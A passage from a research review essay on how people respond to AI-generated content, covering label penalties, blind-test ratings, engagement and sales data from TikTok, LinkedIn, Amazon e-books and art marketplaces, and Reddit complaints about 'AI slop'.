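The evidence for informational writing is weaker. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) tested a short text about nutrition in a German online experiment. Labelling the text as AI-written made no meaningful difference, but only about 42% of those who read the labelled version later reported that it had mentioned a source. If the label affects only people who notice it, a 6.2% penalty would shrink to about 2.6% on average, which a study of ordinary size would be unlikely to detect. The experiments on creative writing told readers plainly who the author was, but someone scrolling through a feed may overlook a small notice, as many of the German participants seem to have done.

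### What readers prefer when nobody names the author

Blind tests, in which participants don't know who made each piece, often favour AI. The best-known example is Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*. They took poems by ten well-known English-language poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in each poet's style, without selecting the best results. In the study, 1,634 people each read ten poems and guessed which were AI-generated. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and were more likely to think a person had written the AI poems than the poets' own.

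In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery told some participants that the poems were by people, told others that they were by AI, and told the rest nothing about the author. Readers gave lower ratings when they believed AI was the author, yet they rated the AI poems above the human ones overall. Porter and Machery think the AI poems appealed because they were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence from AI. The participants weren't poetry experts, who might have valued the difficulty.

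The results follow the pattern of the invented table above, and the pattern isn't limited to poetry. Wu and colleagues, who measured AI writing on LinkedIn, cite three other studies in which readers rated AI text above human text when they didn't know who wrote it. They also cite research in which people liked the same art more when they thought a person had made it than when it had an AI label.

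A recent test with newer models than ChatGPT 3.5 also found no sign that readers dislike AI's contribution when they don't know about it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3, rewrite six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020. They asked 214 regular LinkedIn users to rate one original and three rewritten posts each, without mentioning AI. The researchers had predicted that the rewritten posts would seem more trustworthy and transparent because they were clearer, but on average users rated them no higher or lower than the originals.

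When participants later judged whether AI had altered each post, 49% of their answers were correct. Three of every four posts were altered, so anyone who called them all AI would have been right 75% of the time. Joos and colleagues noticed that participants who weren't sure assumed a human author, which partly explains the low score.

The most detailed prompt was to polish the post and add an idea that wasn't in the original. Readers rated these posts as more trustworthy and transparent, even though the model had made up the new idea and nobody had verified it. High ratings in a blind test can therefore reflect the appearance of quality. Someone who later learns that the idea was invented has a good reason to think less of the post because of its quality, not just its origin.

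Poor quality alone doesn't seem to explain the backlash, because an AI label lowers the ratings even of pieces that people like in blind tests. But these results may not apply to much of what fills people's feeds. Researchers tend to choose short, competent texts, and people read them once. A shrimp-shaped Jesus or a made-up reading list would probably get lower ratings. Readers may also tire of a style that pleased them at first, as Ruthenis did with Deep Research's summaries. Raj made a similar point in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, saying that the study "does not speak to the quality of AI-generated creative goods at all".

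### Why a label lowers the rating

The simplest proposed explanation for the penalty is that people value a poem partly for the effort behind it, as they might value a hand-knitted jumper more than an identical one from a factory. Raj and colleagues asked some of their readers how much effort they thought a piece had taken, and those who believed AI had written it gave lower estimates. Among readers who gave similar estimates, the penalty disappeared, and in two experiments they rated the work higher when they believed AI had written it.

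How authentic the writing seemed explained the penalty more consistently. In every experiment that measured authenticity, readers found the same text less authentic if they believed AI was involved. Readers who found it equally authentic gave it similar ratings whoever they believed the author was. In two experiments the researchers also tested whether readers felt that AI threatened their identity, but this did not explain the penalty.

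This kind of analysis can't establish a cause, because the researchers varied only the label and measured perceived effort and authenticity. A reader who already dislikes a story may call it lazy and inauthentic for that reason. A better test is to vary the effort itself. In experiments by Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025), AI labels on social media made viewers feel less of a bond with the creator, but signs of greater effort softened the reaction, according to a summary by Prolific, which supplied the participants.

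Effort also doesn't easily explain one of Raj and colleagues' results. Readers penalised a story written by a person with AI as much as one written by AI alone, even though the person had presumably done some of the work. Readers may have assumed that the person had done almost nothing.

Altay and Gilardi reached a similar conclusion about news headlines in 2024. In two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants, people found headlines labelled "AI-generated" less accurate and were less willing to share them. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. In the second experiment, some participants read a definition of "AI-generated". The definitions ranged from AI improving the style of a journalist's text to AI doing the whole job. Altay and Gilardi concluded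 that the label aroused suspicion because people took it to mean AI had written the entire headline.

Some people who make things with AI expect this reaction. For *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a producer of finance content who had used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout. The producer hadn't disclosed this, because viewers might assume the entire post was AI-generated and scroll past. Another artist described the backlash against an animator who had used AI only to correct colours. These are only two creators' accounts, but in both the same label covers a minor edit and a fully generated piece.

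More precise labels might help if the trouble is that readers assume too much. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed six AI-generated images with short or detailed labels to 105 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates. Participants found the detailed labels clearer and more informative, but they didn't think more effort had gone into the images and were no more willing to like or share them. Every AI image carried some label, so the experiment doesn't measure the penalty for labeling an image as AI-generated. The detailed labels named the model and warned that the picture might not show real events, but they didn't describe anything a person had contributed, which Altay and Gilardi's result suggests readers would need to know.

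People also judge the person who used the AI. In 2025 Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll published four experiments in *PNAS*, with 4,439 participants, on AI use at work. People expected colleagues to think less of them for using AI, and participants did rate employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got help from another source. In a simulated hiring task, managers who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to choose a candidate who used it every day. The penalty was smaller when AI was clearly useful for the task, so participants seem to have objected more to using AI to avoid work than to the technology itself.

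Schilke and Reimann found much the same in 13 experiments on trust, which LeeYouk summarises. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not a rule required the disclosure. Li and Lu found that people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it wanted to protect somebody's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money, but they still trusted a publisher more if it used photographs.

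*Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people greatly overestimated how much others relied on AI to communicate, compared with themselves. This belief makes it easier to judge others harshly. People also preferred others to be open about using AI. Since that openness lowers trust, writers who use AI have a reason to keep quiet, and readers who suspect this have a reason to distrust unlabeled writing.

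If the penalty is partly a judgement of the person, the origin explanation needs a small correction. Some readers may object less to a machine making the piece than to someone letting a machine do work they had a duty to do themselves. This is close to Willison's definition of slop, which depends on the sender's conduct. It would also explain why many people don't object when AI makes something for their own use.

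### What makes readers call a text slop

People can also reject a text as AI-generated without seeing a label. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Chantal Shaib and colleagues interviewed specialists in writing, philosophy and language technology about what makes a text slop, and turned the answers into a list of problems, such as irrelevance, incoherence, repetition and an unsuitable tone. Annotators then marked the passages that showed each one and decided whether each text as a whole was slop.

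The annotators' overall verdicts on whether a text was slop were somewhat subjective, but they correlated with judgements of particular qualities, including coherence and relevance. This supports the quality explanation, since a text that wanders off the subject is annoying whoever wrote it. However, readers who have already decided that a text is slop may look for faults to justify the decision.

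Repetition and irrelevance are also common in human writing. An editor would mark them in an essay from 1990 without calling it slop, so the word seems to add a belief about where the faults came from. A further test could give two groups the same faulty passages and tell one group that a tired person wrote them. If that group finds as many faults but rarely says "slop", readers are using the word both to criticize the writing and to guess where it came from.

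So and Long (2026), in *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop*, go further and doubt that a piece's quality can be judged from the piece alone, arguing that its value or harm depends on who makes it, who engages with it and why. They use "slop" for a condition in which so much AI content looks competent that people can no longer rely on the signs they once used to recognise good work. In their view, software that detects and removes AI content wouldn't fix this, because people's ability to judge has broken down.

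The invented idea in the LinkedIn experiment is a small example of the condition that So and Long describe. Specific, lively detail used to suggest that the author knew something, and readers still treated it that way when a model had made it up. So and Long's argument is hard to classify under the three explanations. Signs of quality like this stop working because AI content is abundant, as the volume explanation requires, but the harm is that people lose the ability to recognise quality. Neither a single post nor an experiment in which each participant rates one story can show that loss.

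### How labels affect the posts without them

Labels can also change what people think of unlabelled content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, whose experiment LeeYouk describes, showed people true and false claims illustrated with human-made or AI-generated images, and tested the effect of labelling the AI-generated ones. The labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images, but they also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with labelled ones. Participants treated the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, although it only identified the image as AI-generated.

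This makes a label penalty harder to measure in a mixed feed. Suppose that people believe half of all posts before any are labelled, and that afterwards they believe 45% of the labelled posts and 53% of the rest (these numbers are invented too). The gap between the two kinds of post would be 8 points, but the label has lowered belief in the AI posts by only 5. The other 3 points come from increased belief in the unlabelled posts, which include the many AI-generated posts that platforms fail to label.

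Trust also depends on whether people think AI wrote all of the content or only some of it. In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested whether people trusted Airbnb hosts less if they thought AI had written the hosts' profiles. Joos and colleagues note that humans had written all the profiles. When participants believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles, they distrusted the hosts they thought had used AI, but when they thought AI had written every profile, they didn't trust the hosts any less. The researchers called this the "Replicant Effect", after the artificial people in *Blade Runner*.

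This experiment bears on the volume question more directly than most, because it varied how much of the content people believed was AI-generated. If suspicion simply grew with the amount of AI content, it should have been greatest when AI had supposedly written everything, but it was not. Instead, people seem to have penalised AI when they could compare it with something human. Joos and colleagues mention a similar result for video, where AI alterations reduced trust most when people saw them next to unaltered recordings. But readers in Raj and colleagues' experiments saw a single piece, with nothing to compare it with, and still penalised the AI. Trust in a host and enjoyment of a story may work differently, and neither is the same as irritation with a crowded feed.

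### A simulated forum with AI tools

Of these experiments, *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a real flood of AI-assisted content. In January 2025, the researchers built a Reddit-like discussion site and recruited 680 participants, chosen to represent the American population. Groups of five spent ten minutes on each of three subjects: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

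The control groups had no AI. Every other group had one of four tools, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o: a chatbot beside the discussion, suggestions for opening a conversation, feedback on draft comments, or ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. Nobody had to use the tools, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether any comment they read came from AI.

All four tools increased the average length of comments. People with the chatbot averaged 28.6 words per comment, compared with 18.8 in the control groups. The conversation starters also spread the discussion more evenly among each group's five members and made replies more likely.

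People in the groups with the chatbot or the conversation starters found other participants' comments less informative and of lower quality than the control groups did. Participants also rated the replies they received lower, except in the groups with ready-made replies, where ratings were slightly higher. Dislikes rose with every tool. Many participants described the AI's writing as generic or impersonal, and Møller and colleagues found that conversation got worse after someone used AI in a thread, even among people who weren't using it.

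It is unclear why readers thought less of the comments. In the groups with the chatbot or the conversation starters, fewer than one in five comments shared text directly with the AI's output, so most were at least partly in the participants' own words. The longer comments may have been tedious, or the AI may have steered everybody towards the same bland ideas. Suspicion that others were using AI may also have contributed. When asked which members of their group had used AI, participants in the control groups named 14% of the others, although nobody in those groups had a tool. Participants in the groups with tools named between 38% and 44%, which was still an underestimate, since 94% of those with the chatbot had used it at least once.

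Møller and colleagues varied the tools but not the share of AI-written comments, so their results can't separate the effects of volume and quality. The groups with tools had more text and, by their own account, worse text. A forum version of the split-ballot survey would vary the share of AI-written comments and ask about both single comments and the whole discussion. The results are also less certain than 680 participants might suggest, because members of a group read the same discussion, which makes their answers more alike, and the researchers tried each tool in only about 25 groups. Half an hour with four strangers can't show how people react after months of such conversation.

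The participants still liked the tools, giving average scores between 3.5 and 4 out of 5 when asked whether they would use them on a real platform. They wanted help with their own comments but did not enjoy the discussions when everybody had it. The economic model of congestion describes the same conflict between each writer's interest and everybody else's.

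## What people do: engagement and sales data

People who tell pollsters they dislike AI-generated content may still watch it, like it and buy it. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, an AI label lowered readers' ratings of a piece but had no detectable effect on how many gave up 10 cents to read another. Platforms and marketplaces record millions of similar choices made outside surveys and experiments. But they don't distribute AI-generated content at random, so the people who make it and the people who see it may differ from everyone else.

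### AI labels on TikTok

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared how audiences responded to TikTok posts before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. The version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026 covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a summary in the Science Says newsletter. Posts with an AI label received 7–8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall than comparable posts without one.

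That loss seems small next to the 49% of Americans who told Pew they would like a painting less if AI had made it. Both figures can be right, though, because people can like something less and still engage with it.

TikTok's data alone can't show that viewers objected to the label. The labelled posts come from creators who follow TikTok's labelling rule, and may differ from the many AI-generated posts that go unlabelled. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* examined 354 TikTok accounts that post almost nothing but AI-generated content, and found that they left about half of it unlabelled. Likes also depend on how many people see a post, so if TikTok's recommender system showed labelled posts to fewer people, likes would fall even if no viewer objected.

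Carney and colleagues also ran eight preregistered experiments, in which the label again reduced engagement. They attribute the drop to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond that followers feel with a creator who doesn't know them, and not to doubts about quality, wariness of artificial content or a general aversion to AI. People who knew about the AI felt 14.5% less connected to the creator and thought the creator had put in 15.6% less effort.

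When the label named Photoshop's neural filters, which are AI tools inside a photo editor, people assumed the work had taken more effort, and the difference in connection disappeared. This tests the role of effort directly, which Raj and colleagues' experiments did not, but mentioning Photoshop may also suggest that the creator started with their own photograph. According to Sherlock Communications, a study in the journal *Electronic Markets* found that content presented as "AI-enhanced" got more engagement than content presented as "AI-generated", but less than content presented as human-made. Viewers may care more about how much of the work the person did than about how hard it was.

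These results support the origin explanation, with the correction that people mind the absence of a creator more than the use of AI. If so, labels should matter most for vloggers and others whom viewers follow for their personality, and least for pages like the one behind Shrimp Jesus, which give viewers nobody to feel close to.

The penalty may also shrink as people get used to AI. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a large randomised field experiment with virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products. Highly realistic characters disclosed as AI generally provoked negative feelings, but they drew more engagement than less humanlike ones among people who had already interacted with virtual influencers.

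Other researchers have found no label penalty. Tubefilter (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which labels made little difference to engagement. Sherlock Communications describes a 2025 conference paper, possibly one of the two, in which labels helped the 911 participants recognise AI-generated content but didn't significantly change how likely they were to like, comment or share. An experiment of that size could easily miss an effect as small as TikTok's. Suppose 30% of people would like an unlabelled post and a label cuts this by 7%, to about 28%. With 911 people split into two equal groups, the margin of error for the difference would be about 6 percentage points, three times the effect.

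### AI writing on LinkedIn

Undisclosed AI use seems to increase engagement. Wu and colleagues found that LinkedIn posts with more signs of AI writing got slightly more engagement than the same author's other posts.

Comparing posts by the same author removes differences between people. If a consultant with 50,000 followers writes with AI and gets 800 reactions per post, while a student with 200 followers writes without it and gets 10, comparing the two would credit AI with reactions that came from the consultant's larger following. Wu and colleagues instead asked whether posts with a higher AI score than usual for their author also got more engagement than usual for that author, holding the month and day of the week constant. The analysis covered 559,149 posts by 106,968 people, because it excluded more than 300,000 authors who had only one post in the data.

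For each 0.1 increase in the AI score, which EditLens gives on a scale from 0 to 1, engagement rose by 1.5% and comments by 1.9%. The median post had 76 reactions and comments, so a 0.1 increase corresponded to about one more reaction or comment.

Ordinary features of the posts explained nearly all of the difference. Posts that scored 0.1 higher were 3.0% longer, and since a doubling in length went with 24% more engagement, the extra length would account for about 0.9% more. They were also 11.9% less likely to contain a link. About 23% of posts had a link, which went with 17% less engagement, so having fewer links would add about 0.5%. Together, length and links account for roughly 1.4 points of the 1.5% difference. Wu and colleagues tested ten features, including requests to comment, share or follow, which together explained 92.4% of the association. LinkedIn readers therefore seem to respond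 to long posts without links, which people can also write without AI.

Wu and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of 44,936 authors' posting histories. Those whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half and posted 10.7% more often. Those whose score fell by at least 0.1 got 6.4% less engagement per post but posted 4.5% more often. Wu and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gains. Someone who has just decided to build an audience might start using AI, post more often and choose more popular subjects at the same time.

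### Why creators gain by keeping quiet

The TikTok and LinkedIn results are compatible. A longer post affects every reader, including those who don't know that AI lengthened it, while a label affects only readers who see it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a post would get 100 likes without AI and 105 with it. If an AI label then reduces likes by 7%, the post gets about 98. The creator gets the most likes by using AI without disclosing it, and a creator who discloses it gets fewer than one who never used AI. The 7% comes from TikTok, where posts are mostly videos. Wu and colleagues suggest testing whether labels, or browser extensions that reveal AI text, would change the pattern they found on LinkedIn.

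Joos and colleagues found that LinkedIn users were poor at recognising posts that AI had altered. People can't avoid what they don't recognise, so their engagement with unlabelled posts is weak evidence of whether they mean what they tell pollsters. A fairer test is how they respond when they know AI was used, and on TikTok they gave a few percent fewer likes.

### Books that don't disclose their AI text

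Buying is a more serious choice than liking because it costs money. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied self-published genre fiction on Amazon, such as romances, thrillers and fantasy novels. They ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the results to daily sales. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. The table compares launch sales, which include pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale.

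| Share of the text flagged as AI | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue | Best-selling 5% of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | about 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

On average, a book with more than 25% AI text sold about half as many copies as a book with none. The books had no labels, so a label penalty can't explain the gap. Readers may have disliked the books with more AI text, which would fit the quality explanation. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel in which books flagged as AI from their previews also got lower ratings. But a book by an unknown pen name may sell badly however good it is.

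The highest-earning AI-heavy book made $643,000 on 80,431 copies, and the AI-heavy share of all copies sold rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. Many readers were willing to buy such books, at least when nobody told them about the AI.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the volume of AI books has hurt authors who don't use AI. In their main comparison, 19.2 times as many books were selling in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but they brought in only 8.9 times as much money, which would mean that the average selling book earned less than half as much. This exaggerates the decline, because the sample contains almost no books from before 2023. Nearly every book in it was new in early 2023, while by 2026 it included three years of older titles, which normally sell less. Even with a constant number of releases per quarter, the catalogue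 would have grown 13-fold by early 2026.

Comparing launches avoids this problem because it measures every book over the same length of time on sale. Launch revenue per selling book was lower for books released in 2025 than for those released in 2023 in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it was lower in seven of the eight, and that decline can't come from low-earning AI books pulling down the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI spread latest and least, and where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35%.

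This is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that AI books took sales from other books. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before falling, and genres differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Books without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places where AI-heavy books were rarest and about 63% where they were most common, but part of that gap would be expected anyway, because any kind of book takes more places as its share of the catalogue grows.

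The sales data show authors losing income, but Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may benefit from more choice and lower prices. The volume explanation of the backlash depends on readers finding it more tiresome to search, and sales records don't show how long anyone looked before buying.

### 3D models that buyers seemed to shun

CGTrader is an online marketplace for digital 3D models, which game designers, architects and film-makers use. Between June 2025 and May 2026, AI-generated models made up 17.6% of uploads but only 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue, according to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026*. Fortune reported the figures as a sign that consumers were snubbing AI products (Rogelberg, *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*).

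The percentages for uploads and purchases aren't comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show that buyers rejected AI models. The first covers one year's uploads, while buyers choose from a catalogue of more than two million models, most of them older. CGTrader says that listings grew by 18.5%. If that means the whole catalogue, the year's uploads made up about 16% of it by the end, and the year's AI models less than 3%. By that estimate, AI models' share of purchases was about the same as their share of the catalogue. Their share of purchases also rose from about 1% to 3.5% over the year. However, they made up 2.6% of purchases and only 1.1% of revenue, so the average AI model sold for a little over 40% of the average price.

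CGTrader's customer survey is better evidence of dissatisfaction. Of the buyers who answered, 20% had tried AI models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only with heavy editing and 5% said they worked well. Only about one in six of those who had tried them was satisfied. The company's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, told Rogelberg that customers want high quality, so they tend to prefer human-made models, "at least at this point". People who print 3D models were the most cautious, and they have a practical reason to be, since a model with gaps in its surface can fail in the printer, whoever made it. This is some of the clearest support for the quality explanation, because these buyers' standard has little to do with taste.

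Many of CGTrader's sellers would disagree with its presentation of the year as one of growth. Sales rose by 5.1% but the average price fell by 9.7%, which implies about 5% less revenue to share among more listings. In July 2026, CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* described significant drops at CGTrader and its rival TurboSquid.

Rogelberg also describes research by Dennis Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis on smartphone apps, whose numbers surged after the release of AI coding agents. Fewer of the new apps attracted more than ten reviews. Zhang suggests that inexperienced people may be making worse apps, or that customers may value signs of human work in a product. Both possibilities match explanations of the backlash. The findings don't establish causation, and Zhang calls the evidence slight.

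### Images that buyers chose knowingly

Buyers of stock images behaved differently. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, Waikar (2025) describes a study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam of a large online marketplace. In December 2022, the marketplace began to accept AI-generated images and required sellers to label them. It kept these images out of some markets, such as those for editorial use, so Goldberg and Lam could compare markets with and without them.

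In the markets that allowed AI, the number of new images each month rose by 78% and total sales rose by 39%. Buyers knew which images were AI-generated when they bought them. Purchases of images made without AI fell, and the number of artists not using AI dropped by a further 23%. The quality of the human-made images improved, probably because the weaker artists left.

Labels reduce likes on TikTok but didn't stop sales here, probably because of what buyers want the images for. Someone choosing a picture for a pamphlet has no bond with its creator, so there is little for a label to damage. A flat picture also has to meet a lower standard than a 3D model, since it only needs to look right.

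Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists share drawings in the style of anime and manga, has required creators to mark AI-generated work since October 2022 and lets users hide it. Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, collected 15.2 million works posted there between January 2022 and January 2024. New works per week rose by more than 50% after AI-generated work arrived, but views and comments didn't rise to match.

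By April 2023 AI-generated works were receiving 32% of bookmarks, roughly in line with their share of uploads, but they received only 12% of comments in 2023. Wei and Tyson suggest that users feel human artists are more connected to their work, an explanation that resembles the weaker bond in the TikTok study. Much of the added AI work was also sexually explicit, and people may be less willing to comment on that in public, whoever made it.

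AI works got more views than human works in the middle of the popularity range, but at the top human works got three times as many as AI works. Wei and Tyson therefore expected amateurs to suffer most, and they found that established users as a group stayed about as active as before. But in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) looked more closely at artists who hadn't adopted AI as their main tool, and found that illustrators lost bookmarks and posted less after a prominent image generator launched. Those who drew subjects that AI users had flooded, such as Pokémon, cut back the most. Comic artists, who have to keep a style consistent from one panel to the next, were less affected.

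### What engagement leaves out

A platform can count people who react to a post, but a person who reads it with irritation and scrolls on leaves almost no trace. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts (the numbers are invented):

| | People who react | People who feel indifferent | People who feel annoyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Post B | 110 | 590 | 300 |

Post B gets 10% more engagement than post A, so a recommender system that predicts engagement would show it to more people. But a survey would find 300 annoyed readers for post B and none for post A. Engagement data and opinion surveys can therefore rank the same posts differently and both be accurate.

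People also comment for reasons other than enjoyment. Some LinkedIn authors promise to send something to anyone who comments with a particular word. Authors asked for comments in only 3.1% of posts, but those posts got roughly 60% more comments than the same author's other posts. The 20% of authors who used AI most asked for comments in 3.4% of their posts, compared with 1.0% for the 20% who used it least. Wu and colleagues point out that many platforms treat such requests as spam, and cite earlier research that found widely shared content was often not widely liked.

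Engagement figures for individual posts may not capture the strongest reactions. In Sprout Social's survey, about 40% of users said they had unfollowed, muted or blocked an account over content that felt like slop. People who block an account or leave the platform don't see its later posts, so they can't show disapproval by not liking them. Sales figures have a similar gap, because readers pay for a novel before finding out whether it is any good.

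### How each creator can gain while the platform gets worse

Suppose ten writers each publish one post a week, and their readers give 1,000 reactions a week in total, so every writer gets 100. One writer then starts using AI and publishes two posts a week. If the 11 posts share the reactions equally, this writer gets about 182 and the others about 91 each, which gives the others a good reason to use AI too.

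Once all ten writers publish two posts, each is back to 100 reactions, and readers have twice as many posts to get through. If readers tire of this and give only 800 reactions in total, each writer gets 80. A writer who alone went back to one post would do even worse, with about 42 reactions, a nineteenth of the total.

The example assumes that readers have limited attention. Pixiv's record supports this, since uploads there rose by half without a matching rise in views. Wu and colleagues see the same danger on LinkedIn, where AI may be helping individual creators while making the site worse for everyone. Their method couldn't detect such damage, though, because it compares posts within the same month, and a general decline in readers' enthusiasm would lower the engagement of every post and so not show up in the comparison. Detecting it would require several years of data on LinkedIn's total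 engagement and the time people spent there, which only the company has.

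## What users complain about, and how they accuse one another

Written complaints usually include a reason, unlike engagement figures. Zhixin Li and Jaime Banks of Syracuse University collected such reasons from Reddit for the definition of slop they published in October 2026.

### Complaints in six Reddit forums

Li and Banks gathered 516 posts and comments from six subreddits (Reddit forums), all containing "AI slop" or a variant spelling and written between 1 January 2023 and 7 October 2025. Two of the subreddits, r/AIfreakout and r/aifails, are about AI in general. The other four, such as r/youtube and r/FacebookAIslop, are about platforms where people often come across slop.

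Li read each item, looked at the picture or video it referred to, and gave each idea in the item a short code, such as "merged body parts". Li then sorted the codes into subthemes and the subthemes into four themes, without using a list prepared in advance, and Banks reviewed the result. One comment can contain several ideas, so the theme counts add up to 598 rather than 516.

| Theme | Items | Subthemes |
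|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Visual errors 108, immoral scenes 92, incoherent stories 63, falsehoods 39, no human author 35 |
| Platforms pushing slop | 110 | Saturated feeds 43, worsening platforms 41, loss of control 30, suspicious engagement 19 |
| Resistance | 103 | Blaming those responsible 60, warnings of harm to society 25, attempts to avoid slop 24 |
| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment 68, nostalgia for the older internet 12 |

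About 59% of the items mentioned a defect. Users pointed out blended faces, cats with human bodies and a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit". One user described parents who had given up prescribed treatment after watching AI-generated advertisements. Complaints about immoral scenes often concerned cruelty, such as puppies left on train tracks, and several users asked why the black cat was always the villain. These complaints fit the quality explanation only loosely, because a beautifully drawn picture of a puppy on a train track would also upset people.

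Users complained about saturated feeds in only 43 items, or 8%, describing a "tsunami" of videos with the same cat in slightly different plots. In even fewer, 35, they objected that no person had made the piece. When someone posted an AI-generated picture in support of transgender children, commenters liked the message but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Another user reluctantly agreed that even Elsagate, a scandal over unsuitable YouTube videos aimed at children, had involved more artistry and effort than AI slop.

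Complaints about defects outnumber complaints about saturation by seven to one among the items Li and Banks collected, but the way they collected them favours complaints about defects. They searched for a phrase that implies poor quality, and someone who objects to all AI pictures, including the good ones, may just write "AI". Members of r/aifails also post errors because errors are the forum's subject.

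People are also more likely to comment on a mistake in a particular post than on the volume of AI-generated content. Suppose someone scrolls past 50 AI-generated videos, comments on the five with the worst mistakes and later writes one post about how many such videos are in the feed. A count would include five complaints about quality and one about volume, even if the other 45 videos were the main reason for that person's irritation.

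The boundaries between subthemes are also uncertain. Li and Banks put "repetitive" and "recycled" under saturation but "generic" and "no originality" under the lack of a human author, so a complaint that all slop looks alike could fall under either. Only Li coded the items, so we can't tell how often a second person would have coded them the same way. A broader measure of volume would include all 110 items about platforms, still about a third of the number about defects.

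The sample ends a week after OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2. Li and Banks expect that complaints about visual errors may fade as the tools improve. The posts are good evidence that people object for all three reasons, but because they come from slop forums, they can't show how common each objection is among everyone else.

### What users try, and why they think it fails

Users described blocking channels, reporting videos, cancelling subscriptions, signing petitions and moving to other platforms. One was thinking of going back to cable television. Some had erased a decade of viewing history or clicked "not interested" hundreds of times and still found slop in their feeds. Others complained that autoplay turned itself back on.

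Li and Banks think these controls fail because platforms designed them for a different purpose. A "not interested" button adjusts the recommender system's estimate of one person's taste, but it doesn't exclude a whole category. Filtering by keyword is difficult too, because unrelated videos often carry the same popular hashtag. Filtering by AI label would miss many of the cat videos, since platforms mostly require labels on realistic content, not cartoons.

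People for whom the button worked had little reason to post about it, so the button probably fails less often than forum posts suggest. An auditor could test this by opening two new accounts, pressing "not interested" on every AI-generated video in only one of them, and comparing the next 500 videos in each feed.

More users assigned blame than described ways to avoid slop. They blamed the people who make it, whom they called "sloppers" and "grifters", as well as advertisers and technology executives. Users ridiculed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for liking an AI-generated image. This anger at people rather than machines fits Willison's view that slop is a kind of bad manners.

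### People who enjoy it

Even in these forums, people expressed enjoyment in 68 items, more than the number in which they complained about saturated feeds. They called the videos funny, cute, educational or a guilty pleasure, and one person claimed never to skip them. Some who liked a piece argued that it couldn't be slop, because slop is low-quality. If people stop using the word for anything they enjoy, a search for "slop" will mostly find complaints about bad pieces, whatever people think of AI-generated content as a whole.

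Fans of Italian Brainrot, a TikTok craze, know that its characters are made with AI, and the narrator's exaggerated Italian AI voice is part of the joke. Weedon and colleagues interviewed the artist Fabian Mosele for their proceedings. Mosele regards slop as a genre that lets people reclaim something they otherwise feel they can't escape, and likes that people can invent characters that no entertainment company owns.

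Alexios Mantzarlis of The Indicator, a publication about online deception, separates "expressive" slop, which its makers usually label and most viewers know is artificial, from "deceptive" slop, which some viewers believe is real. Weedon and colleagues compare slop to graffiti because one person may value a piece that another considers rubbish. Brainrot fans are evidence against a strong version of the origin explanation, because they know the characters are AI-made and seek out more of them. They fit the volume explanation better, since they want the extra items.

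### Human artists accused of using AI

People who object to AI-generated work often rely on appearance to decide which work is AI-generated. An early victim was Minh Anh Nguyen Hoang, a digital artist in Vietnam who works as Ben Moran. Moran posted a picture called *A Muse in Warzone* to r/Art, Reddit's main art forum, whose rules forbid "memes, AI, filters, or other low quality work", according to PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated*. The moderators removed the picture and banned Moran permanently.

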